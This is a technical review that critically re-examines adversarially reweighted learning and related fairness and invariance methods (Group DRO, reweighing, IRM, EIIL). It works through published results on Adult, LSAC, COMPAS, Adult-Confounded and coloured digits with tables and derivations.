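Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on the Adult, LSAC and COMPAS datasets. LSAC has records for 27,479 law students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. Their version of COMPAS has 7,215 defendants. They deleted race and sex before training and used them only to measure the AUC for Black people, white people, men, women and the four combinations of race and sex. The classifier was a network with two hidden layers. They chose its settings by overall AUC, without group information, and averaged the results of ten runs.

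Lahoti and colleagues compared the method with ERM, robust optimisation and two methods that use group membership, inverse-probability weighting and MinDiff. Inverse-probability weighting gives each person a weight of one divided by the share of records that are in the person's group, or that are in that group and have the same label. MinDiff adds a penalty for differences between groups, here in the false positive rate. For robust optimisation, they tried the tuning procedure of the 2018 paper and a version tuned for overall AUC. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group and the AUC of the smallest group.

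| Method | Adult, lowest | Adult, smallest | LSAC, lowest | LSAC, smallest | COMPAS, lowest | COMPAS, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.790 | 0.824 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| Robust optimisation, original tuning | 0.843 | 0.891 | 0.638 | 0.677 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Robust optimisation, tuned for AUC | 0.869 | 0.933 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| Inverse probability, group | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.679 | 0.759 |
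| Inverse probability, group and label | 0.877 | 0.932 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.678 | 0.764 |
| MinDiff | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.942 | 0.798 | 0.832 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

ARL did best on Adult by both measures, and its overall AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.907. On LSAC it gained about one point over ERM, but MinDiff, which was given the group labels, did slightly better. On COMPAS it lowered the lowest group AUC but raised the AUC of the smallest group.

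The gain on Adult went mostly to women. AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942 for Black women, the smallest group, and from 0.881 to 0.927 for white women, but only from 0.879 to 0.881 for white men. White men became the group with the lowest AUC under ARL, so the max-min score was 0.881. ERM's max-min score of 0.867 is lower than any group's average AUC because the lowest group differed from run to run. Results varied most for Black women, with a standard deviation of 0.024 under ERM. Only about 6% of Black women in Adult are high earners, so their AUC depends on a small number of people.

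Robust optimisation was a strong competitor only on Adult, where tuning it for AUC brought it within about a point of ARL. On LSAC and COMPAS it did far worse than ERM. Another reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper asked for results on a dataset where robust optimisation clearly helps, perhaps one with few noisy outliers. Without such results, ARL's wide margins on LSAC and COMPAS are stronger evidence that robust optimisation was weak there than that searching for identifiable errors is valuable.

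MinDiff reduced the false positive gap between the sexes to only 2 to 5 points on the three datasets, as it was designed to do. But on Adult it lowered overall AUC by five points and also lowered the worst-off group's AUC.

### How much of the gain came from the label

Lahoti and colleagues plotted the weights for the Adult dataset and found two clusters, one near 1 and one near 4. Low earners whom the classifier labeled correctly had weights near 1, and misclassified people had higher weights. But high earners had high weights even when the classifier labeled them correctly, so the adversary had partly learned to correct for the scarcity of high earners.

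That correction may account for much of the benefit to Black women. Inverse-probability weighting raised their AUC to only 0.883 when the weights depended on the group alone, but to 0.932 when they also depended on the label. Changing the adversary's inputs had a similar effect. Their AUC was 0.879 when the adversary received only race and sex, 0.907 when it also received the label, and 0.942 with the standard adversary, which received the label and the other features. Lahoti and colleagues did not report results for an adversary that received only the label. Those results would show how much the features add, and whether ARL does better on Adult than simply giving rare labels more weight.

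The weights also adapted when Lahoti and colleagues changed the share of high earners among women in the training data. When 10% of women were high earners, those women had much higher average weights than the others. As the share rose, their weights fell and those of low-earning women rose. An adversary that isn't given the label can't adapt this way because it must give high-earning and low-earning women the same weight.

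### Why COMPAS showed no clear gain

Lahoti and colleagues offer two explanations for COMPAS. One is that race and sex are hard to identify in that dataset. A linear model given the features and the label predicted race and sex with the following accuracy.

| | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90% | 94% | 61% |
| Sex | 84% | 58% | 78% |

These figures support the explanation only weakly. As with race in Adult, the 94% for race in LSAC may only reflect the size of the larger group. And sex was easier to predict in COMPAS than in LSAC, where ARL did help.

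The paper's variants provide stronger evidence against this explanation. When the adversary was given everyone's race and sex as well as the label, the lowest group's AUC on COMPAS was 0.681, only slightly above ERM's 0.674. If the main obstacle had been that the adversary couldn't identify the groups, this information should have helped more.

The other explanation is noisy labels. The COMPAS label records arrests, which are an imperfect measure of who committed another crime, and reweighting can't distinguish a mistaken prediction from a mistaken label. Label noise would also fit the poor results of robust optimisation on this dataset. Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on Adult but not on COMPAS.

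A third reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues found the result "not only surprising but also concerning", because prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased and should reveal something about race. The reviewer argued that if race can't be identified there, the groups that matter may be unidentifiable in many other applications. The meta-reviewer, summing up the discussion, called a clear explanation "of critical importance" because so many researchers use COMPAS as a benchmark. In a footnote to the published paper, Lahoti and colleagues say that their accuracy for race matches earlier work. They believe, without a formal study, that the demographic signals are probably present but too weak.

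### Fewer women, or more wrong labels

In two further experiments, Lahoti and colleagues altered Adult's training records and tested the classifiers on unaltered ones. They first varied the share of women while keeping the total fixed. ARL gave a higher AUC for women than ERM or robust optimisation at every share. Surprisingly, ERM did worse for women as their share rose. Adding women meant repeating some women's records and dropping men's, so the classifier had less information to learn from.

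They then reversed the income labels of randomly chosen people. With $\alpha=0.2$, robust optimisation did about as well as ARL while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell sharply above that level. ARL also got worse as noise increased. The experiment supports the argument that ARL resists outliers better, but only at noise levels that would make most datasets nearly unusable.

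Random errors are also the easiest kind for ARL to ignore, because they don't form a region that a linear rule can find. But if police arrest people in one neighbourhood for conduct they overlook elsewhere, the wrong labels cluster by address, and an adversary given addresses as input can find them and raise their weight. The classifier would then learn the biased labels more thoroughly than under ERM.

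### A comparison of fourteen classifiers

The most favourable independent evidence comes from Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*. They ran 14 classifiers ten times on each of four datasets. Two used Californian census records from 2018 to predict who had public health insurance and who was employed. The others concerned law school admission and whether diabetes patients returned to hospital. The sensitive attribute was always sex. They measured accuracy and the average odds difference,

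$$\frac{(\text{FPR}_w-\text{FPR}_m)+(\text{TPR}_w-\text{TPR}_m)}{2}$$

where the subscripts stand for women and men. Ghosh and colleagues named ARL as one of four methods that did consistently well, and the only one of the four that never saw anyone's sex. By comparison, the fair clusters of Zemel and colleagues had unstable accuracy on all four datasets, and the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues was accurate but somewhat unstable in its fairness. Robust optimisation without group labels was inaccurate on two datasets.

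The detailed results are less favourable to ARL. Its fairness varied widely between runs on the insurance data, and it didn't equalise the odds on the employment data. It was stable and fair on the law school and diabetes data, but ordinary logistic regression and a random forest trained without any fairness constraint did about as well, so there was little unfairness for ARL to remove. The fairness measure can also miss unfairness, because its two differences can cancel. A classifier with a false positive rate ten points higher for women and a true positive rate ten points lower would get a perfect score of zero.

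Ghosh and colleagues also imitated unreliable demographic data by reversing the recorded sex of between 10% and 90% of people. ARL's fairness hardly changed on three of the datasets. This is a practical advantage, but an expected one, since ARL never uses the recorded sex. Ghosh and colleagues add that anyone who deploys such a method still needs some demographic data to check that it keeps working.

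### Twenty known people against none

Many organisations know the sensitive attribute of a few people, for example because they tested a model before release. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021) asked in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* whether a small amount of such data is more useful than ARL. Their simplest approach trains a model on the known people to guess everyone else's sex, then uses those guesses in an ordinary fairness method. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* includes such estimated attributes among the settings it classifies.

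One of the ordinary methods was Prejudice Remover, which penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and sex. Ozdayi and colleagues also developed BiFair, which learns a weight for every training example, as ARL does, but sets the weights to shrink the fairness gap measured on the people whose sex is known. All methods trained a logistic regression. The table gives their results on Adult. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and low earners. The odds gap is the average of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel here.

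| Method | People whose sex is known | Balanced accuracy | Odds gap | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.822 | 0.156 | 0.303 |
| ARL | None | 0.820 | 0.146 | 0.289 |
| Prejudice Remover | About 20 | 0.821 | 0.108 | 0.254 |
| Prejudice Remover | 1% | 0.820 | 0.074 | 0.226 |
| Prejudice Remover | Everyone | 0.820 | 0.082 | 0.234 |
| BiFair | About 20 | 0.818 | 0.078 | 0.223 |

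When group membership was known for about 20 people, both methods reduced the gaps much more than ARL, with almost no loss of accuracy. ARL's reduction of the odds gap was smaller than the standard deviation of its results between runs. Prejudice Remover did slightly better when group membership was known for 1% of people than when it was known for everyone. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest that errors in the guesses may have acted as a form of regularisation.

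The other dataset records whether a bank's customers open a deposit account, with age as the sensitive attribute. On this dataset, ARL had slightly smaller gaps than Prejudice Remover with 0.1% of ages known, except in true positive rates, where ARL did worse than ERM. ARL lost two points of balanced accuracy, while Prejudice Remover lost one.

These experiments measure gaps between groups, but ARL aims for max-min fairness, which permits such gaps. Ozdayi and colleagues didn't report how well each method performed on the worst-off group. A logistic regression is also less able than a neural network to improve on one group without getting worse on another.

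The weights help explain why ARL left the gaps on Adult almost unchanged. About 30% of men and 11% of women in Adult are high earners. The weights near 4 have roughly the effect of counting every high earner four times, which raises those shares to 63% and 33%. Men's odds of a high income are still 3.5 times women's, so sex predicts income as strongly as before.

Ozdayi and colleagues also tested the reweighing method of Kamiran and Calders, another of the four consistent performers in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues. It weights each example by the share its combination of sex and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by that combination's actual share. High-earning women get a weight of about 2.2 and high-earning men about 0.8, and the weighted share of high earners becomes 24% for both sexes. This removes the correlation between sex and income from the weighted data,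 but unlike adversarially reweighted learning, it requires knowing or guessing each person's sex.

### Weights that break a correlation without group labels

Qi and Ardeshir (2023), in *Improving Identity-Robustness for Face Models*, aim for the same effect without group labels. Suppose a model must detect smiles, and one person smiles in 90% of their training photographs while another smiles in 10%. The model can lower its loss by recognising the people instead of the smiles. Qi and Ardeshir describe ARL as a generalised form of robust optimisation, and argue that such methods rely on the model's losses or features to identify the group. That may not work when the groups are individual people and the task is unrelated to their identity.

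Their method takes the missing information from an existing face-recognition model, which converts each photograph into a list of numbers $z_i$ so that photographs of similar faces get similar numbers. Among photographs with the same label, photograph $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how similar two faces must be to count as neighbours. The weight is small when many similar faces have the same label. Suppose there are ten photographs of each person, $\tau$ is small, and the recognition model gives all photographs of one person the same numbers. The first person's nine smiling photographs then get weights of about 1/9 each, and the single one without a smile gets a weight of about 1. Smiling and not smiling count equally for that person, and the same happens in reverse for the other, so identity no longer predicts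 the label.

ARL raises a photograph's weight only if the adversary finds it in a region where the classifier makes mistakes. Weights computed with a separate face-recognition model depend only on how the faces and labels are distributed, so they can counter a shortcut before it causes any errors. However, the face-recognition model may be as sensitive as the group labels it replaces. It must also represent the trait that is confounded with the label, so whoever chooses the model needs some idea in advance of which trait that is.

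## What happens to adversarial reweighting when the correlation is reversed

ARL raises a person's weight only where the classifier makes mistakes, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut makes few mistakes while the training correlation holds. In the Adult-Confounded training records, predicting that every man is a high earner and every woman is not would be correct for 94% of each of the four subgroups. Because accuracy is equal across subgroups, max-min fairness gives little reason to abandon this rule. The rule is wrong only for low-earning men and high-earning women, who make up 6% of the training records but 94% of the test records. Reweighting can therefore prepare a classifier for the reversal only if the adversary finds these people.

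### Resampling within subgroups

Creager and colleagues built the dataset by importance sampling, which draws some records more often than others to imitate a different population. They kept Adult's original division into training and test records and the original size of each subgroup. Within subgroup $s$, they drew people with label $y$ in proportion to

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(Y=y\mid s)}{P_{\text{Adult}}(Y=y\mid s)}$$

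For example, 31% of non-Black men in Adult's training records are high earners, and the target was 94%. Each high earner in that subgroup therefore appears about three times on average, while only about one in eleven low earners appears at all. The published base rates imply the following average number of copies per person.

| Subgroup | High earners, training | Low earners, training | High earners, testing | Low earners, testing |
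|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 3.0 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Non-Black women | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 0.07 |
| Black men | 4.9 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Black women | 1.0 | 1.0 | 24 | 0.06 |

Because the weights depend only on subgroup and label, high-earning women in the altered data have roughly the same mix of ages, jobs and working hours as before, and only the base rates differ. The resampling hardly changes the training records of Black women, because 6% of them were already high earners.

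### What ARL lost in training and gained in testing

Creager and colleagues compared ARL with ERM and with their own method, EIIL, which splits the training data into two environments and trains the classifier toward scores that mean the same thing in both. All three methods used a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and ARL's adversary was linear, as in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. For each method, they tried 20 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on the test records, so all the test scores are optimistic.

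| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.7% | 31.1% |
| ARL | 72.1% | 61.3% |
| EIIL | 69.7% | 78.8% |

ARL gave up about 21 points of training accuracy and gained 30 points of test accuracy. To see where they came from, let $T$ be a classifier's accuracy on typical people, meaning high-earning men and low-earning women, and let $E$ be its accuracy on the exceptions. Then

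$$\text{training accuracy}=0.94\,T+0.06\,E,\qquad \text{test accuracy}=0.06\,T+0.94\,E$$

provided that the classifier is as accurate on its own training records as on new people of the same sex and income. Creager and colleagues don't report $T$ and $E$, but solving the two equations gives these estimates.

| Method | Typical people | Exceptions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 27% | 62% |
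| ARL | 73% | 61% | 67% |
| EIIL | 69% | 79% | 74% |

ARL was 24 points less accurate than ERM on typical people and 34 points more accurate on the exceptions. Overall, it was therefore less accurate on the training data, where typical people outnumber the exceptions by almost 16 to 1, and more accurate on the test data, where the ratio is reversed. The last column estimates accuracy on data in which sex and income are unrelated. ARL's improvement there is only about five points because its loss on typical people offsets most of its gain on the exceptions.

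A later experiment supports this reading of the scores. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, rebuilt Adult-Confounded so that 90% of men and 10% of women were high earners. They tested each classifier on new records with the same base rates, records where half of every subgroup were high earners, and records with the base rates reversed. ERM's accuracy was 92.4%, 66.8% and 40.7%, respectively. The average of the first and last figures is 66.6%, almost exactly its accuracy on the balanced records.

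Huang and colleagues estimated how much a classifier can learn without the shortcut, though they didn't test ARL. They trained a classifier by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a classifier if its scores could be improved separately within any environment, and used four environments based on people's known race and sex. The classifier was about 79% accurate on all three test sets. ARL's estimated accuracy of 67% suggests that ARL fell well short of what the other census columns allow, although the two experiments used different networks and base rates.

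### How much extra weight the exceptions need

Reweighting requires a large correction to cancel the shortcut. Of every 100 men in the training records, 94 are high earners and 6 are not. For the two groups to carry equal total weight, each low-earning man must count $94/6\approx16$ times as much as each high-earning man. High-earning women need the same factor relative to low-earning women.

On the ordinary Adult dataset, Lahoti and colleagues found weights that clustered near 1 and near 4. If ARL gave the exceptions four times everyone else's weight in Adult-Confounded, the share of men's weight that belonged to high earners would be

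$$\frac{94}{94+4\times 6}\approx 80\%$$

Likewise, 80% of the weight assigned to women would belong to low earners. The rule based on sex would still be right for 80% of the weighted data, about as good as the 79% that Huang and colleagues obtained without it. A factor of four would therefore weaken the shortcut, but the classifier would gain little by dropping it.

The weights in this calculation come from another dataset, and ARL's formula doesn't limit them to 4. It gives every record a weight of at least 1 and lets the adversary distribute additional weight equal in total to the number of records. An adversary that picked out exactly the exceptions, 6% of the records, would give each of them a weight of $1+1/0.06\approx17.7$. They would then carry 53% of the total weight, slightly more than enough to cancel the correlation. The formula therefore allows large enough weights, and the obstacle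 is whether the adversary can identify the exceptions.

### A pattern that a linear adversary cannot represent

Suppose ARL's linear adversary adds $a$ to a person's total if they are a man, $b$ if they have a high income, and $c$ for everyone. People who are otherwise alike then have these totals:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Man | $a+c$ (exception) | $a+b+c$ |
| Woman | $c$ | $b+c$ (exception) |

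The totals for the two exceptions add up to $a+b+2c$, and so do the totals for the two typical cases. The adversary therefore can't rank both exceptions above both typical cases, whatever values it learns. The exceptions form an exclusive-or pattern, because each meets exactly one of two conditions, being a man or having a high income.

The adversary can still single out one kind of exception. Low-earning men are about 4% of the training records, so if the adversary concentrated on them alone, each would have a weight of about 26. High earners would then carry only 38% of men's weight, but that is still more than their 6% of women's weight, so being a man would still predict a high income. As the classifier improved on low-earning men, the adversary could shift weight to high-earning women and later back again. Averaged over many such shifts, the weights might cancel more of the correlation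 than any single set of weights could. Creager and colleagues don't report the weights, so we don't know whether this happened.

The adversary can more easily give higher weights to one income label, as it partly did on the ordinary Adult dataset. But such weights multiply both sexes' odds of a high income by the same factor, so men's odds in the Adult-Confounded training records would remain about 245 times women's.

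Creager and colleagues ran a comparison to explain EIIL, and its results suggest that better-targeted weights would have helped. They kept EIIL's two environments but removed the penalty that makes scores mean the same in both. This left ordinary training with equal total weight on each environment, so each person in the smaller one counted for more. If the smaller environment contained exactly the exceptions, each exception would count about 16 times as much as each other person, which is the factor needed. The actual environments came from an ERM classifier's outputs and may not match that split.

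This simple reweighting reached 78.6% accuracy in training and 69.2% in testing, better than ARL on both. ARL therefore gave up more training accuracy than it needed to for its gain in test accuracy. A nonlinear adversary could represent the exclusive-or pattern directly, but it might also overfit to outliers, and Creager and colleagues didn't try one on this dataset.

### Coloured digits

Creager and colleagues also tested ARL on images of handwritten digits, where it did much worse. The task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The dataset's makers reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label for 85% of the 50,000 training images but only 10% of the test images.

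| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on colour | 85.0% | 10.1% |
| ERM | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| ARL | 88.9% | 20.7% |
| EIIL | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Classifier trained on grey images | 75.3% | 72.6% |

ARL barely reduced the model's reliance on colour. Assuming it correctly classified nearly every test image with the expected colour, it correctly classified only 12% of the others, compared with 4% for ERM.

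The classifier's training accuracy of 88.9% is also too high to come from a general rule. When colour and shape indicate different labels, colour is right more often in training, so the best expected accuracy for any rule based on the two is 85%, achieved by following colour. The classifier must therefore have memorised some individual training images, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

The digits needed a smaller correction than Adult-Confounded. Giving images in which colour and label disagree twice the weight of the others would reduce colour's weighted accuracy to 74%, just below the 75% available from shape. ARL's poor result suggests that it gave the extra weight to the wrong images. The images in which colour and label disagree form another exclusive-or pattern, so a linear adversary would have the same difficulty as with sex and income. Tuning may explain part of the difference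 between the two datasets, because on the digits Creager and colleagues started from published settings instead of searching for the best ones on the test data.

Reweighting can also overcorrect, so that a classifier scores well on reversed data by using the shortcut backwards. Learning from Failure, a method published in 2020, trains a deliberately biased classifier and uses its mistakes to weight the examples for another classifier. With its default setting, it scored 15.0% on the coloured digits in training and 90.0% in testing. Creager and colleagues point out that it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggested, which works only because the test reverses the correlation. With another setting, it scored 96.6% in training and 30.6% in testing.

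### Networks that fit every training example

Reweighting can also have little effect on large neural networks, because they can often classify every training example correctly. Weighted training minimises $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$, where $w_i$ is example $i$'s weight and $\ell_i$ its loss. Once every loss is close to zero, multiplying some of them by 16 changes little.

The logarithmic loss allows a more exact statement. Let $m_i$ be an example's margin, which is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. For large margins the loss is approximately $e^{-m_i}$, and

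$$w_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log w_i)}$$

A weight of 16 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 16\approx2.8$. This matters when margins are around 3, but if training continues until they reach 100, the model fits the weighted and unweighted examples almost equally well.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton reported this effect. Weights influenced their networks early in training, but the influence faded. Penalising large parameters restored some of it, while dropout did not. In 2020 Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that enlarging a network that could already fit all the training data could increase its errors on minority groups, even when they gave those groups more weight. Discarding examples from the majority worked better. Zhai, Dan and colleagues later proved that a broad class of reweighting methods, including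 ones that change the weights during training, gives sufficiently large networks nearly the same solution as ERM. Mild regularisation doesn't help if the network still fits the training data.

Reweighting can still work in a network that fits almost all its training data. Creager and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM classified all the training images correctly, but only 60.3% of the test images in its worst group. Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever known group has the highest loss, raised that figure to 84.6%, with 99.1% accuracy in training. The Group DRO settings came from an earlier paper in which Sagawa and colleagues stress that regularisation is important.

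Specifying only some groups for Group DRO can reduce accuracy on the others. In a synthetic experiment, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) omitted one subgroup from the groups specified for Group DRO and gave that subgroup its own shortcuts. Group DRO was less accurate than ERM on the omitted subgroup, and the gap widened as the subgroup grew, because ERM improved with more examples from it and Group DRO did not.

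Memorisation by a large network can't explain ARL's result on Adult-Confounded. The classifier's training accuracy was 72.1%, so it still misclassified more than a quarter of the records, leaving many errors for ARL to reweight. Memorisation is more plausibly part of the explanation for the coloured digits, where ARL's training accuracy exceeded that of the best possible general rule, although it was still far from fitting every image.

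### What the test scores can prove

Adult-Confounded clearly exposes the weakness of ERM. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) argues that a benchmark of this kind is useful only if an ERM classifier's accuracy differs substantially between groups, and finds that one popular image dataset fails this requirement. On Adult-Confounded, ERM's estimated accuracy is 97% for typical people and 27% for the exceptions, a difference of 70 points.

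It is harder to tell whether ARL still relied on sex, because the reversal also lowers the overall share of high earners from about 65% to 35%. That change alone can produce a gap between training and test accuracy. For example, a classifier that predicted a high income for everyone would not use sex, yet its accuracy would fall by about 30 points.

For any classifier with the same true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) for both sexes, the gap is

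$$\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}\approx0.30\,(\text{TPR}-\text{TNR})$$

where the true negative rate is the share of low earners whom the classifier gets right. ERM's gap of 62 points is far above the maximum of 30, so it must have treated men and women with the same income differently. ARL's gap is only 11 points. A classifier that was right about 85% of high earners and 48% of low earners, regardless of sex, would score 72% in training and 61% in testing, almost exactly as ARL did. The scores don't show that ARL was blind to sex, but they are no proof that it wasn't.

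The same change affects the comparison with EIIL. A classifier that correctly classified 59% of high earners and 90% of low earners in each sex would match EIIL's scores. It would benefit from the reversal because low earners become more common. EIIL beat ARL by 17.5 points in testing, but its estimated lead on data with no correlation between sex and income is about 7.5 points. Some of its advantage may therefore come from predicting fewer high incomes, or from linking sex to income in the opposite direction from the training data.

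ARL's test accuracy of 61.3% is also below the 65% that always predicting a low income would score. But the constant prediction scores only 35% in training, so it averages 50% over the two datasets, compared with 67% for ARL. The test score alone is therefore not enough to judge what ARL learned. Accuracy for each sex at each income would be more informative, but Creager and colleagues didn't publish it.

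They did publish calibration curves, which compare a classifier's scores with the share of people at each score who are high earners. EIIL was well calibrated on the test records and ARL was not. Here too, the changing share of high earners complicates the result. If a classifier blind to sex is perfectly calibrated in training, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are high earners in the training records, but only about 41% are in the test records. Reweighting can also distort ARL's scores before any reversal, because the weights may change the share of high earners in the data the classifier learns from.

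Creager and colleagues also drew separate curves for the four subgroups on the training records. ARL's curves differed noticeably, while EIIL's were closer together, which the researchers take as an improvement in group sufficiency. But this is weak evidence that EIIL ignored sex. If high earners of both sexes get similar scores, and low earners do too, the curves for men and women must be far apart in these records. At a score where half of the women are high earners, more than 99% of the men with that score would be too. In confounded training data, a classifier can bring the curves together by using sex, which the audit is meant to detect.

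### How many people the test records represent

The original test set has 590 records of high-earning women. Resampling turns them into about 5,100 records, or nearly a third of the altered test set. The repetition is more extreme for Black women. About a tenth of Adult's 16,281 test records are of Black people, and roughly half of those are of women. With a base rate of 4%, only about 30 records are of high-earning Black women, and resampling turns them into some 700.

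This repetition has little effect on the overall comparison. If a classifier correctly classifies 60% of high-earning women, that figure has a sampling standard error of about two points, which is small compared with the 17.5-point gap between ARL and EIIL. For high-earning Black women, the standard error would be about nine points. Adult-Confounded is therefore a poor basis for claims about how well any of these methods works for Black women, one of the four subgroups it was built to study.

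### Whether the classifier could see sex and race

Lahoti and colleagues deleted sex and race before training on Adult. It is unclear whether Creager and colleagues did the same for Adult-Confounded. They write that the model "does not know a priori which features are sensitive", which suggests that both columns were present but unmarked. Elsewhere they say that neither method uses sensitive group information, which could mean that they deleted the columns. The instructions Creager published with the code cover the synthetic data and the coloured digits but not Adult-Confounded. Huang and colleagues, who followed the same construction, list race and sex among the features whose link with income varies.

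The ERM result fits either reading. A classifier given the sex column could label 94% of the training records correctly from that column alone, but ERM reached only 92.7%. Perhaps it had to infer sex from other columns, or perhaps choosing the settings by test accuracy favoured a classifier that hadn't fully learned the shortcut. In the same series of experiments, IRM with randomly assigned environments, which gives the classifier almost no reason to avoid the shortcut, reached 94.7% accuracy in training and 17.6% in testing.

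If the columns were missing, ARL's adversary also had to infer sex from columns such as relationship before it could find the exceptions. This mattered little on the ordinary Adult dataset, where the AUC for Black women was 0.942 with the adversary's usual inputs and 0.932 when Lahoti and colleagues added race and sex. But the exceptions in Adult-Confounded can be defined only by combining sex with income, and a linear adversary can't represent that combination even when given both.

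## Inferring splits of the data and requiring invariance across them

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which beat ARL on Adult-Confounded, takes its penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM was designed for data already divided into environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from data collected under different conditions. In one example, 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another show cows on green pasture. A classifier should rely on the cows' shape rather than the grass, because the link between cows and grass varies between the countries while the link between cows and their shape does not.

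Let $\Phi(x)$ be the representation that a classifier computes from the features $x$. Invariance requires that, for any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid \Phi(X)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb E[Y\mid \Phi(X)=h,\,e_2]$$

for every value $h$ that occurs in both. If $\Phi$ is a single score and the environments are demographic groups, this is group sufficiency, as Creager and colleagues point out.

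Checking the condition at every value is difficult, so IRM uses a simpler test. It multiplies the classifier's output by a number $w$ before converting it to a probability. If the scores already suit an environment, changing $w$ slightly from 1 doesn't lower the loss there, and the slope of the loss at $w=1$ is zero. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, training minimises

$$\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

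where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across enough varied training environments extends to new ones. The proof requires more environments as the size of the representation grows, although two were often enough in their experiments. They did not prove a similar result for neural networks.

The environments must also differ in how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. Two random halves of a dataset contain the same correlations, so comparing them doesn't show which ones are unstable. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can make a sound feature look unstable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, therefore builds its environments by varying the strength of the shortcut.

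### How EIIL chooses the environments

EIIL is for data that nobody has divided. It works in three stages:

1. Train a reference classifier, usually by ERM.
2. Freeze it, and search for the division of the records on which it violates invariance most.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch to be invariant across that division.

In the second stage, each record $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of belonging to the first environment, and the program adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps. Let $s_i$ be the reference classifier's output and $p_i$ the probability it corresponds to. With the logarithmic loss, the search maximises

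$$\left|\frac1n\sum_i q_i\,(p_i-y_i)\,s_i\right|+\left|\frac1n\sum_i (1-q_i)\,(p_i-y_i)\,s_i\right|$$

The term $(p_i-y_i)s_i$ is negative when the reference classifier is right about person $i$ and positive when it is wrong. The total is therefore largest when one environment contains all the errors and the other contains all the correct predictions. Creager and colleagues found that a simpler version of the search produced exactly this split on two datasets.

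Suppose the training data contain 100 men, of whom 94 are high earners, and 100 women, of whom 6 are. A reference classifier that uses only sex gives every man a 0.94 probability of being a high earner and every woman 0.06, so its outputs are 2.75 and −2.75. Each person it classifies correctly contributes $-0.06\times2.75=-0.165$ to the slope, and each person it misclassifies contributes $0.94\times2.75=2.59$. The table compares four ways of splitting these people.

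| Split | High earners among men, first environment | High earners among men, second environment | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions and errors | 100% | 0% | −0.155 and 0.155 |
| High earners and low earners | 100% | 0% | 0 and 0 |
| Men and women | 94% | No men | 0 and 0 |
| Random halves | 94% | 94% | 0 and 0 |

Only the first split produces a penalty. The classifier would do better with more confident scores in the first environment, which contains the 188 people who follow the shortcut, and with less confident scores in the second, which contains the 12 exceptions. Creager and colleagues proved that, for a classifier that relies only on the shortcut, no split violates invariance more than this one.

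The third row is important for fairness. A classifier that uses only sex is already well calibrated for men and for women, so requiring sufficiency across the sexes would not remove this shortcut. EIIL removes it by requiring sufficiency across a different split of the data.

The second row shows that the penalty is an imperfect test of invariance. The same score means opposite things in the two environments, but the contributions from men and women cancel. Creager and colleagues proved a close link between the invariance condition and a different version of the penalty, which treats each range of scores separately.

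In the third stage, the new classifier needs features that work equally well in both environments. Suppose that, for each sex, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have a degree. Then 80% of people with a degree are high earners in each environment, so the classifier can use degrees without a penalty. With two men for every woman, as in Adult, the figure would be 89% in one environment and 67% in the other. Even a sound feature would then look somewhat unstable, though much less so than sex.

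### Which part of EIIL raises the test score

Creager and colleagues tested the method on Adult-Confounded with one part removed at a time. The full method reached 79.8% test accuracy here, slightly higher than in their comparison with ARL. The last three columns are estimates calculated from the training and test scores in the same way as for ARL.

| Version | Training | Test | Typical people | Exceptions | Average of the two |
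|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EIIL | 68.7% | 79.8% | 68% | 81% | 74% |
| Inferred split, no penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% | 79% | 69% | 74% |
| Penalty, random split | 94.7% | 17.6% | 100% | 12% | 56% |

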